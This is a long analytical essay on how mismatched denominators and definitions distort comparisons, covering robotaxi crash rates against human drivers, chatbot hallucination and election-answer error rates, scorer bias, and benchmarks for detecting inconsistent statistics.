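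The article's next paragraph adds an estimate of human drivers' unreported crashes. With those included, human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, and Tesla's crash rate is 3.6 times as high, compared with three times in the headline.

The words "police-reported" could lead a careful reader, or a model, to question the ratio of nine, but there is no similar clue to another mismatch. National statistics often count crashes, while Tesla's figure counts crashed Teslas per mile driven by Teslas. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, counting crashes gives one per 200 miles, while counting crashed cars gives one per 100 miles.

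Waymo explains this problem in the notes to its own safety data. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Electrek's human figure is 2 per million miles, so it evidently counts crashes. Tesla's nine crashes in 500,000 miles are 18 per million, which gives four possible ratios:

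| What the human figure counts | Human rate per million miles | Tesla's rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 2 | 9 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| All crashes, with an estimate of unreported ones | 5 | 3.6 |
| Vehicles in all crashes, estimated | About 9 | About 2 |

The last row uses the closest definition, but its figure is rough because it assumes that unreported crashes involve as many vehicles as reported ones. Nine crashes are also too few for a precise rate. One of them happened in a parking lot, and police statistics usually exclude such crashes. On the other hand, every Tesla had a safety monitor who could step in, so the cars might have crashed more often without one.

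By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that this was nearly four times the human rate. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares the same crashes with three human rates. The robotaxi rate is nearly 9 times the human rate for police-reported crashes, 3.5 times an estimated human rate that includes unreported crashes, and 4 times the rate Tesla gives for its human customers, which is one collision every 229,000 miles.

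Tesla has since introduced another counting rule. In July 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Police statistics have no "notable" category. Even if the word meant police-reported, an average driver would have only about 1.3 such crashes over that distance on average, and a more than 25% chance of having none.

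### How IIHS made the counts comparable

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind the press release, took a more careful approach in July 2026. They started with every report that companies had filed under NHTSA's order from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed it down:

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
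| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

The step from 977 to 736 removed about a quarter of the incidents. Some of the removed incidents happened off public roads, some weren't really crashes (such as a parking gate touching a car), and in others a person was driving. Two more had unusable descriptions.

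In the next and most important step of the correction, the three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and kept the "yes" and "maybe" crashes, which were 22% of the 736.

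This question covers differences in both what the law requires people to report and what they actually report. The researchers didn't need to estimate how many human crashes were missing.

They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since the other companies publish too little mileage data. For the human rate, they used police-reported crashes from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the years when driverless Waymos operated there. They left out freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use, and counted crashed vehicles for both rates.

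Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

People: 901,525 ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The two totals mix the cities in different proportions, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the difference to 67%.

News reports can easily get such a series of steps wrong. IIHS kept 159 of 1,692 reports, or 9%, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* says that IIHS discarded roughly 25% of the crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or wouldn't have been reported to the police. The 25% leaves out the duplicates and the unreportable crashes. A research agent that relied on the article would badly underestimate how much work the comparison took.

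### How much depends on judgement

The study's tables show what would have happened if the researchers had drawn the line elsewhere. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in the sample of 736:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

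Whether Waymo looks much worse or much better than people therefore depends on which crashes are counted. The top row isn't a fair comparison, because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached a police database. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found. Reasonable people could disagree about many of the crashes, and Waymo's rate would still be lower.

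Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs in the reports that police were involved. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes, so the labels seem sensible. Their conclusion that the method probably counts too many crashes as reportable is less convincing. The "no" group is so large that its 16% comes to about 92 crashes, and all three groups together include about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they kept. However, police may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi. If the Waymo count were too low by the same proportion, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the human rate.

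Other limits are harder to quantify. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Police in Arizona count crashes that cause at least $300 in damage, while the threshold in the other two states is $1,000. The researchers had no mileage data by time of day. Austin's result, 3% higher than for human drivers, is based on two Waymo crashes.

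The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed, so nobody inside could be hurt. Having no driver to injure is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that Waymos drive better. The results don't apply to other companies, freeways, or cities where Waymo has since started operating.

### Waymo's own benchmarks

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its result for injury crashes is almost the same as IIHS's, although the underlying rates are very different. The last two rows below show the result of comparing a rate from one source with a rate from the other.

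| Source of the rates | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | People, injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS for both | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo for both | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo for its cars, IIHS for people | 0.67 | 1.49 | 55% lower |
| IIHS for Waymo's cars, Waymo for people | 0.28 | 3.77 | 93% lower |

All four rates have the same name and unit. A system that retrieved one from each source would get two official-looking figures and reach an answer that was far off in one direction or the other.

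The rates differ because IIHS and Waymo correct for unreported human crashes in different ways. IIHS removed the Waymo crashes that people wouldn't have reported, while Waymo keeps every crash with an alleged injury and raises the human rate. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. It then weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

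This last adjustment can be large. For San Francisco, IIHS estimates that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it presumably arises because Waymo's estimate covers busy city streets and IIHS's covers the whole Bay Area. Waymo's choice of area is probably fairer to its cars, but it depends on the company's own statistical model, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check the work. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who also work for Waymo, have since calculated separate human rates for freeways.

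The comparison depends on which outcome is counted as much as on the method. Axios quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver. That fits Waymo's result for serious injuries, which are about 95% rarer. Across all the crashes that IIHS counted, the reduction was 68%, which makes Waymo about three times safer.

### A language model reads the crash reports

Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. Language models are an obvious alternative. Alam, Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking to extract data from 970 Californian collision reports, for example. The more relevant study here is by Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for human drivers. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

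Jang avoided the missing mileage by asking a different question. Given that a crash has happened, is it more or less likely to be of a certain type when the car drives itself? The share of a type doesn't depend on mileage, because the miles cancel:

(crashes of one type ÷ miles) ÷ (all crashes ÷ miles) = crashes of one type ÷ all crashes

The comparison can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't show who crashes more often. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every type, each type's share would stay the same.

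The human side came from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024, which left 828 self-driving crashes to compare. To measure the model's accuracy, Jang used facts that companies also enter in separate fields of the form, which the model didn't see:

| What the model had to determine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the crash was on a public road | 99.6% |
| How badly anyone was hurt | 97.9% |
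| Whether an airbag deployed | 95.3% |
| Whether the automation was engaged | 93.3% |
| Which vehicle struck the other | 86.7% |
| Type of crash | 74.4% |

The model was worse at identifying which vehicle struck the other than its accuracy suggests. It identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 scored crashes where the form did. Companies write these descriptions themselves, and the model tended to follow their wording even though it was prompted to consider only how the vehicles touched. Jang instead used the form's fields to determine which vehicle struck the other.

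### Results that hold under every definition

Jang also had to decide which of the 828 crashes were serious enough to set beside police-reported ones. IIHS chose one rule. Jang used five and accepted a finding only if it held under all of them:

| Rule for including a crash | Crashes included, out of 828 |
|---|---|
| Visible injury, airbag deployment or any vehicle towed | 243 |
| Visible injury, airbag deployment or the other vehicle towed | 119 |
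| Visible injury or airbag deployment | 103 |
| Model's answer to whether a person would report it: "yes" | 230 |
| Model's answer: "yes" or "maybe" | 295 |

The towing rule has three versions because companies often tow a self-driving car that has only a damaged sensor. Under the first version, crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common for self-driving cars as for people. Under the second, there were none. Someone who used only the first version would have reported a large difference that came entirely from how companies collect their cars.

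"Driverless" also needed two definitions. When the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might mistake them for a sample of the whole industry.

In every version of the comparison, crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for self-driving cars than for human drivers (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). These ranges use the broader definition of driverless. The single-vehicle result is more reliable. The model found every single-vehicle crash that the form identified and wrongly added some others, so its errors made the difference look smaller than it was. The form has no field that identifies turns across a path, so Jang could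 only estimate how much errors might affect that result. In one version of the comparison, they could account for the whole difference.

The model's judgements about which crashes were reportable were close to those of the IIHS researchers. On a similar set of crashes, it answered "yes" or "maybe" for 26.8%, compared with their 21.6%. Some of this gap comes from a difference in definition rather than error, because Jang's instructions counted any complaint of pain as reportable and IIHS's rule did not. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, from 21.6 to 26.8, its crash rate would be about 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

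Jang also tested the model by editing 50 descriptions. Adding a fact that should make a crash reportable, such as an injury, had the right effect at least 94% of the time. But edits that should have made no difference changed the answer in 18% of cases. A more basic problem is that descriptions omit facts. The model answered "no" for nearly half of the crashes in which the form named a police agency, almost always because the description didn't mention the police.

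The model didn't find any of the mismatches itself. Jang warned it in the prompt that companies tow their cars as a matter of policy and that a report to NHTSA doesn't show whether a person would have called the police. The experiment is good evidence that a model can help correct a comparison once an expert has identified what is wrong with it. It doesn't test whether the model would point out the mismatches if a user simply asked how Tesla's one crash per 55,000 miles compares with human drivers' one per 500,000.

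### Incident counts are not risk

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the download page for the reports, warns that the counts aren't adjusted for mileage or fleet size. Suppose operator A reports 200 crashes in 50 million miles and operator B reports 20 in 2 million. A has ten times as many crashes, but B crashes 2.5 times as often per mile, so a regulator who restricted A because of its count would be restricting the safer fleet. Counts also make companies with good sensors look worse, because they detect and report more minor crashes. A count of a chatbot's wrong answers is just as hard to interpret without the number of questions it was asked.

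A change in reporting rules also makes it hard to compare crash counts over time. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage unless the self-driving car hit something, it was the only vehicle involved, or the crash met one of the criteria for serious crashes. They no longer have to report most minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. Half of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study were minor ones in which the self-driving car had stopped, so the total could fall a lot without any improvement in driving. The share of reported crashes in which the self-driving car hit something would also rise, because the new rule excludes many of those in which something hit the car.

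NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for finding safety defects. For that purpose, a single report of a car that failed to detect a cyclist can be valuable whatever the mileage. IIHS had asked the agency to require standardised mileage reports and to align the data more closely with other crash records. NHTSA kept the order as it was, arguing that many of the proposed changes would add to companies' paperwork, but it plans a formal rule that could reopen the question.

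There is a strong case for requiring operators to report mileage, since they already know how far their cars drive. But a single total per company wouldn't be enough. Electrek had a total for Tesla and still got ratios from 3.6 to 9. IIHS wants mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately. Crash descriptions matter too. Tesla had redacted all of its descriptions, so nobody outside the company could repeat IIHS's sorting for Tesla's nine crashes.

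*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone comparing deployed AI systems should first write down what they want to measure, which events count, how much opportunity there was for those events, where the systems operated, how the data were collected and what the comparison group is. A regulator can use this list to tell when to stop a comparison. In Tesla's case, the crash counts being compared include different kinds of events, and more mileage data would not change that.

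## Comparing error rates of AI models

An AI model's error rate is its number of errors divided by a number of questions. That second number can vary because a model can decline to answer some questions. Developers and testers use at least three denominators and call the results "error rates" or "hallucination rates" (a *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact). For people who oversee AI systems, this is probably the most important mismatch, because they use these rates to decide which system to trust.

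### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 21 |
| Declined | 16 | 49 |
| *Overall rate*: wrong answers ÷ all questions | 24% | 21% |
| *Rate per answer*: wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 29% | 41% |
| *Rate per miss*: wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |

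Model B has a slightly lower overall error rate than model A and half the error rate per miss, but model A has a clearly lower error rate per answer.

A company that expects a million customer questions can use the overall rate to estimate how many will get false answers. The rate per answer matters to someone reading one of B's answers, since 41% of them are wrong. The rate per miss measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. It is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong overall, because a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%.

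Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, links two of the rates:

overall rate = (1 − accuracy) × rate per miss

For A, this is 0.40 × 60% = 24%. Converting one rate into the other requires the accuracy, but the overall rate can never be higher than either of the other two, because it has the largest denominator.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the rate per miss. In the current version, from October 2026, the firm divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

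OpenAI's September 2025 article *Why language models hallucinate* gives GPT-5-thinking-mini an overall error rate of 26% on SimpleQA, the company's test of short factual questions. The model declined another 52% of the questions, so it failed to answer 78% correctly. Its rate per miss, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was 26 ÷ 78 = 33%.

The test's launch paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives accuracy and hallucination rates for several models that are now old. The last two columns here follow from those figures if partial answers were rare:

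| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (per miss) | Overall rate | Rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than the other two models.

A reader can sometimes detect the unusual denominator by adding a model's accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5's add up to 120%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. Haiku's add up to only 42%, so adding them doesn't help.

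Figures from late 2026 need the same care. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

When Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part. This is different from being wrong on 59% of all questions. A model with that rate and an accuracy of 60% would be wrong on about 24% of them. Argon's rate of 4% means that it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy, though it could have achieved this by declining most of them.

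Because a model can get a perfect hallucination rate by never answering, Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score. At launch, this score added one point for each right answer, subtracted one for each wrong answer and gave nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Model A would score 36 (60 − 24) and model B would score 9 (30 − 21), even though A's hallucination rate is twice B's. The firm's broader Intelligence Index instead weights the two measures separately. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the rate of *not* hallucinating a weight of 5%.

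### Chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections

Several groups tested chatbots on questions about the November 2026 US midterm elections before they took place. The published error rates range from 0% to 48%, and one related figure is 90%.

The 0% figure comes from *AI and Elections*, a report by States United Democracy Center, which works with state election officials. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* summarises a much larger study commissioned by the advocacy group Innovating for the Public Good, and was written by the group's founder, Gardner. The 90% figure comes from *Introducing NewsBench* by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI on news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle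 With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives a narrower figure from the same research. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.

| Study | Date | Questions | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates, mostly in three states | Answers with a verifiable factual error | 0% |
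| Gardner | October 2026 | All questions, on 63 close races and voting | Answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 12% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | How, when and where to vote | Answers outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answers | 29% |
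| Forum AI, from Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Elections as a news topic | Answers with a factual error | 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Voter guides for an address in every county | Guides that named no congressional district | 48% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections as a news topic | Answers with a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

No two rows share both a question set and a counting rule, so a chart of the last column would be almost useless for judging whether chatbots were improving.

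### How 0% and 29% can both be right

The States United Democracy Center found error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The fall to 0% in the later round may not reflect rapid progress, because the earlier round used three basic questions in six states, while the later one used a wider set in three states.

Around 2 February, during the later round, Google also began answering many election questions with only a list of links. These responses counted towards the 0% even though they contained no statements that could be false. They included all 79 responses from one of the three test conditions. ChatGPT kept answering in text, so its improvement is better evidence. But when researchers asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time, and the study didn't count these omissions as errors.

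De la Fuente and colleagues did count omissions. Their 29% includes the 16% of answers that were correct but incomplete or unclear, such as one that left out a deadline. The 12% that were outdated or inaccurate is most comparable to States United Democracy Center's 0%. The remaining gap could come from the different models tested and from harder questions, since de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing rules or a history of disputes.

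Nix (2026) reports in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that "nearly a third" of answers are "incomplete or outdated", apparently referring to this study. That description is fair, but a model that shortened it to "nearly a third are wrong" would give an error rate more than twice the study's.

The study's list of key findings gives differences in percentage points as if they were percentages. It says accuracy "declined 16 percent" in Spanish, but accuracy fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, which is 16 percentage points, or 23% of the English level. The list also describes Spanish answers as "6 percent more likely to be outdated or inaccurate", but that share rose from 12% to 18%, so they were 50% more likely. The body of the study gives the underlying figures, but a model that read only the key findings would probably repeat the mistake.

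Refusals complicate comparisons between languages too. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. If one in ten of the remaining answers were wrong in each language, the error rate across all questions would be 6.8% in Spanish and 8.6% in English. Spanish would look safer only because fewer of its questions were answered.

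### How 48% became an error rate

Schaul and Duncan's results contain all three rates from the invented example. Every American voter lives in a congressional district, but 48% of the voter guides didn't name one. Of the guides that did, 22% named the wrong one. Out of 1,000 guides, that makes about 406 right, 114 wrong and 480 with no answer:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 114 ÷ 1,000 | 11% |
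| Rate per answer | 114 ÷ 520 | 22% |
| Rate per miss | 114 ÷ 594 | 19% |

None of these is 48%, yet *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) has the subheading "A nearly 48-percent error rate". Its text more accurately describes the 48% as cases in which chatbots failed to find the district. A model that read the whole article could detect the contradiction, but one that read only a search result might not.

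The chatbots' ranking also depends on the denominator. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one, Schaul and Duncan explain. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. The article doesn't give enough detail to calculate which chatbot was most reliable when it did name a district.

Forum AI's 90% figure was also interpreted without regard to its definition. Forum AI counts an answer as flawed if it has a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, concludes that the tools are "getting it wrong nearly every time". According to Bloomberg, only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US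 midterms* (2026) reports that Grok had the highest factual error rate of any chatbot, at nearly 52%.

### What still holds across the studies

Comparing two chatbots within each study is much safer than comparing rates between studies, because both chatbots then face the same questions and counting rule. Three of the studies allow this for ChatGPT and Claude:

| Study and counting rule | ChatGPT | Claude |
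|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, factual errors on all news topics | 9% | 41% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answers in English | 11% | 36% |
| Gardner, wrong or outdated answers about voting | 10% | 33% |

ChatGPT did much better under all three definitions. This is good evidence that it gave more accurate answers about US politics and voting in 2026, even though neither chatbot has a single correct error rate. It is weaker evidence about the companies' best models. De la Fuente and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, because people could use it without a subscription.

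### Tools, attempts and subsets

Two scores can also differ because one model had help. Google's suite of factual tests includes one part in which models answer from memory and another in which they can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for models from 2025:

| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
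| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

GPT-5 beat Claude in both columns. But comparing Claude's score with search to GPT-5's score from memory would put Claude 17 points ahead. The two parts may use different questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure exactly how much search helped.

Whether the model searched the web may also explain some of the election results. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, web search was available, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only about a third of those answers were complete.

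The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it scores 50% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, if the tester gives credit for any success in four. A tester may also use only part of a benchmark. Raschka notes that the Intelligence Index uses only the hard subset of a science test called CritPt v2, so a score on that subset shouldn't be compared directly with a score on the whole test.

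Even with matching settings, a small gap in error rates can be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so two benchmarks of "harmlessness", for instance, may measure different things.

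### Accurate scorers and distorted comparisons

Testers often use a program or another model to mark answers and justify this with a single accuracy figure for the scorer. Crayton argued in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (October 2026) that this figure isn't enough. A scorer can be accurate overall but make different errors in the two groups being compared, which distorts the measured difference between them.

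For each group, the scorer's bias is

bias = (false positives − false negatives) ÷ number of responses

and the error in the measured difference is one group's bias minus the other's. If the scorer is equally biased in both groups, the errors cancel. If it is too harsh on one and too lenient on the other, they add up.

Crayton asked six models about 180 cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a check of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 score was 0.916 out of 1, which most researchers would accept. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the prompt. Here are the results for the two prompts at those extremes, with 48 responses each:

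| Prompt | Unsupported claims, reference marks | Unsupported claims, automatic scorer | Scorer's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spontaneous" | 27 (56%) | 34 (71%) | +15 points |
| "Soft cue" | 10 (21%) | 8 (17%) | −4 points |
| Difference | 35 points | 54 points | +19 points |

These samples are small, and the differences in false-positive rates were not statistically significant. A larger check used 300 matched sets of responses, in which the same models answered the same questions under different prompts. Telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than neutrally asking it to reconsider, according to the automatic scorer. The difference was 2.3 points according to the reference marks, and could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scoring methods.

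The reference marks also came from a language model, so the experiment can't establish which scorer was right. A second model also put the difference at 2.3 points, which makes the automatic scorer the more likely source of the error. The arithmetic is correct whichever scorer was right, and it applies to comparisons between models as well as between prompts.

Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. Across all news topics, Claude had a 41% error rate and Grok 43%. A slight difference in how the judges treated the two could reverse that order. The 32-point gap between ChatGPT and Claude is much more reliable. If the judges were wrong about 14% of each chatbot's answers, always in ChatGPT's favour and against Claude, they could create a gap of at most 28 points.

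### What a summary would have to notice

A model that summarised the election studies would have to detect that the 48% counts missing answers, that the 29% includes correct but incomplete ones, and that some of the answers behind the 0% contained no text to check. It would also have to keep the dates and chatbot versions with the figures. Most of this information is in the original reports, but much of it is missing from the headlines.

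There seems to be no published test of whether models notice incompatible definitions without a hint. One encouraging example is The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an AI-written article that compares eight outlets' coverage of chatbots and the midterms. GLM-5.3 wrote it, with Claude Opus 5 as a judge. The article points out that the published error rates come from different studies, question sets and months, and concludes that they don't support a single correct rate.

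The article is a "coverage brief", a format for comparing how outlets framed the same event, so the models probably had instructions to look for differences. Yet its opening summary contrasts Gardner's 5.1% for all questions with 13.9% for questions about voting without mentioning that the two figures also count errors differently. The 5.1% covers clear factual errors, while the 13.9% explicitly includes outdated answers.

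## Testing and training models to detect mismatches

No published benchmark seems to measure how often a model notices, without a hint, that two statistics use different definitions. The closest benchmarks use either nonsensical questions or documents with planted errors. Both are good starting points for a better test, and they also show why a detection score means little without a false-alarm rate.

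### Errors planted in long documents

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIND, a benchmark built from professional documents, mostly financial reports and economic analyses. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each document, such as a total that doesn't match the rows above it. Each inconsistency took about two hours to create and review. A model has to list every inconsistency it can find, quote the conflicting passages and explain the conflict.

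GPT-5 did best and found 64% of the planted errors in the 375 test documents. The paper's abstract says that the best models miss "almost half", but GPT-5 missed 36%. It found 87% of the errors in reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which average 10,000 tokens, but only 43% in municipal bond disclosures, which average 123,000. There seem to be no published scores for the flagship models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

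FIND is easier in one way than noticing a mismatch in ordinary use, because the prompt tells the model to look for errors. The errors are also conflicts within a single document, and Lovering and colleagues deliberately left out anything that requires outside sources. By contrast, region A's 8% and region B's 15% don't contradict each other, and their definitions may be in two separate sources.

Experts also judged a sample of GPT-5's suggestions and found that 52.5% were real inconsistencies, including many that the documents' authors had missed. The other 47.5% is a share of the model's suggestions, not a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound comparisons that a model wrongly flags. FIND can't provide that rate because it has no set of passages known to be sound.

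### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether a model objects to a bad question instead of answering it. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, the second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terms and look legitimate but are nonsense. Three models judge whether each response clearly objects, partly objects or accepts the nonsense.

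| Model | Clear objections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so they use the extra reasoning to work out an answer instead of checking whether the question should be answered. Arena didn't test this explanation, but it points to a real risk that a model comparing mismatched statistics could use all its reasoning to calculate how many times larger 15% is than 8%, without checking what each percentage is a share of.

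In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the project's own page, added the chat version of GPT-5.5. The model clearly objected to 34 of the 100 questions and partly objected to another 39, so counting partial objections would raise its score from 34% to 73%. Ashita Orbis' critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark mixes detection with response style because it heavily rewards clear refusals. The criticism seems fair, since a model can recognise a problem, mention it politely and still try to help.

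Arena's description doesn't mention any sensible questions as controls, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the design. If the design has none, a model that objected to every question would score 100%.

### Pairs that differ in one definition

A better test would use pairs of statistics that differ in only one definition. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have tried parts of it on other tasks.

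Start with two comparable series and their metadata, then change one field in one of them. The untouched pair is the control. Invented places work best, because a model can't remember their figures and the change doesn't create a false statement about a real country. For youth unemployment in regions A and B, the changes could be:

| Field | Control, same for both regions | Mismatched version, region A only |
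|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Share of the youth labour force | Share of all young people |
| Boundary | Ages 15 to 24 | Ages 15 to 29 |
| Unit | Change since 2020 in percentage points | Change since 2020 in per cent |
| Counting rule | Looked for work in the last four weeks | Registered with the employment agency |
| Reference period | March 2026 | Average for 2021 |

Each change also needs a second control in which the two descriptions have the same meaning but different wording. For example, one figure could be a share of "the youth labour force" and the other a share of "young people who are either employed or unemployed". Without this control, a model could get a perfect score by flagging a mismatch whenever two descriptions use different words.

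*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) offers a precedent for a mismatch benchmark. It includes 67 "traps", each made by changing one detail of a problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of them, and a trap qualified only if a leading model could solve it. According to the paper, this favours the strongest models. A mismatch benchmark should therefore use humans to edit its problems, or at least models that nobody plans to test with it.

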